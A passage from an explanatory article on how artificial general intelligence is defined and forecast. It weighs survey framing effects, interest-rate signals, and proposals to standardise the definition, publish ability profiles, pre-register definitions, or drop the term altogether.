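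RAND reports that framing a question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The change between the two surveys was about as large, and many people took it as a sign that experts had become much more optimistic about progress. Comparing the surveys is still informative, since both dates moved in the same direction.

The dates are now weak evidence. The researchers gave them before any of the current models existed, and put only a 10 per cent chance on reaching the first milestone by 2027. In early 2026, forecasts from prediction markets and from trends in computing power centred on the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. These forecasts reflect different definitions of AGI as well as different opinions.

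Financial markets provide another kind of forecast. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that the arrival of AGI should show up in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. As a rule of thumb, he adds about one point to real rates for each extra percentage point of economic growth. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and he attributes part of this to spending on AI, but Astra's release added little. Investors evidently do not expect explosive growth. They may still think Astra can learn like a person, because a very capable system could take years to affect growth.

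A common definition would make forecasts easier to compare, but it would not make forecasters agree. RAND found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Some expect current methods to keep working, and others expect them to stall.

### Adopting one standard

The most ambitious remedy is for everyone to adopt a single definition. This has worked in astronomy. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and textbooks changed even though some astronomers still object. An agreed definition of AGI would let courts apply contracts that mention it and let forecasters find out who was right. It would also stop companies from choosing whichever definition suits their latest model.

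But little money depended on Pluto's status, and astronomers had a body whose decisions they were used to following. AI has no such body. Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by a company that would profit from it to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The definition may be good, but it is not independent. Aguilera Briones therefore recommends asking of any proposed standard who wrote it, who gains, who certifies the results and who may revise it, and also argues that countries which import AI need institutions able to challenge a definition supplied with the product.

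A single standard would also encourage developers to train models for its test. They learned to do this with puzzles like those in the early ARC benchmarks, and they would have far more reason to do it for an official test of AGI. If people need the term for different purposes, a standard that suited psychologists would leave employers to invent their own.

Majumdar adds that even after everyone has agreed on the tasks and the pass mark, no computer procedure could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it was AGI. Someone could build a system that first runs an arbitrary program and behaves like an AGI only if that program eventually stops. A procedure that could always identify AGI could then also tell whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved to be impossible. The result also rules out a system that infallibly certifies itself as AGI.

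The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every case, but testers can still collect good evidence about one particular model. No procedure can verify every possible piece of software either, for the same reason, yet engineers test software all the time and aircraft fly safely.

### Publishing profiles, or at least the definition

A more modest proposal is to replace the single verdict with a profile of abilities. Burnell and colleagues recommend this, and Hendrycks and colleagues report such a profile alongside their total score. Marcus and Huang could disagree about what "AGI" means and still accept the same scores for memory. A business could also track only the abilities it needs, as with McKinsey's list.

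Ability profiles shift some of the disagreement to the choice of which abilities to measure and which people to compare with. Some decisions also need a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a contract has ended. Lawyers could write the condition for ending it in terms of one or two measured abilities, which would at least be possible to check.

The easiest remedy is to state the definition with every claim, which would supply the details that Majumdar finds missing. Huang could have written that Astra, when its software preserves its reasoning, learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people who complete them. That claim is impressive and anyone can check it, but executives probably avoid such claims because they are much less exciting than "AGI has arrived".

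This approach doesn't require people to agree on a definition, so it could start at once. But a speaker can look at the results first and then pick a definition that fits them. Preventing this requires a further rule that the definition should be on record before the test. Forrester met that condition, and so did Marcus and Brundage, who went further by leaving the decision to a panel.

### Dropping the term

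Some critics want to abandon the concept of AGI altogether. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call it a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that belief in AGI does harm now by encouraging politicians to expect software to solve problems such as homelessness, and by helping companies obtain public money and avoid regulation. Their example is a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed as part of a spending bill. They advise anyone who hears about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to cover up.

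Part of their case is outdated. They described chatbots as proficient only at predicting words from other words, and doubted that such programs could do science autonomously. AI has since helped settle some of the hardest open questions in mathematics. But their political argument does not depend on AI being weak. If a city lacks homes because its residents vote against new buildings, a machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis does not change how they vote.

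Lawmakers in the EU and California already do without the term "artificial general intelligence", and safety testers don't need it to find out whether a model can break into a computer network.

Researchers would find the term harder to give up. Many of them want a name for the difference between a chess program and a mind that can take on almost any task, and they would soon invent another. Companies are already adopting language that makes the problem worse. Altman told his interviewer that people at OpenAI talk less about whether they have reached AGI than about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". That phrase is no easier to define than AGI, and it gives outsiders no point at which they could check whether the company has reached its goal.
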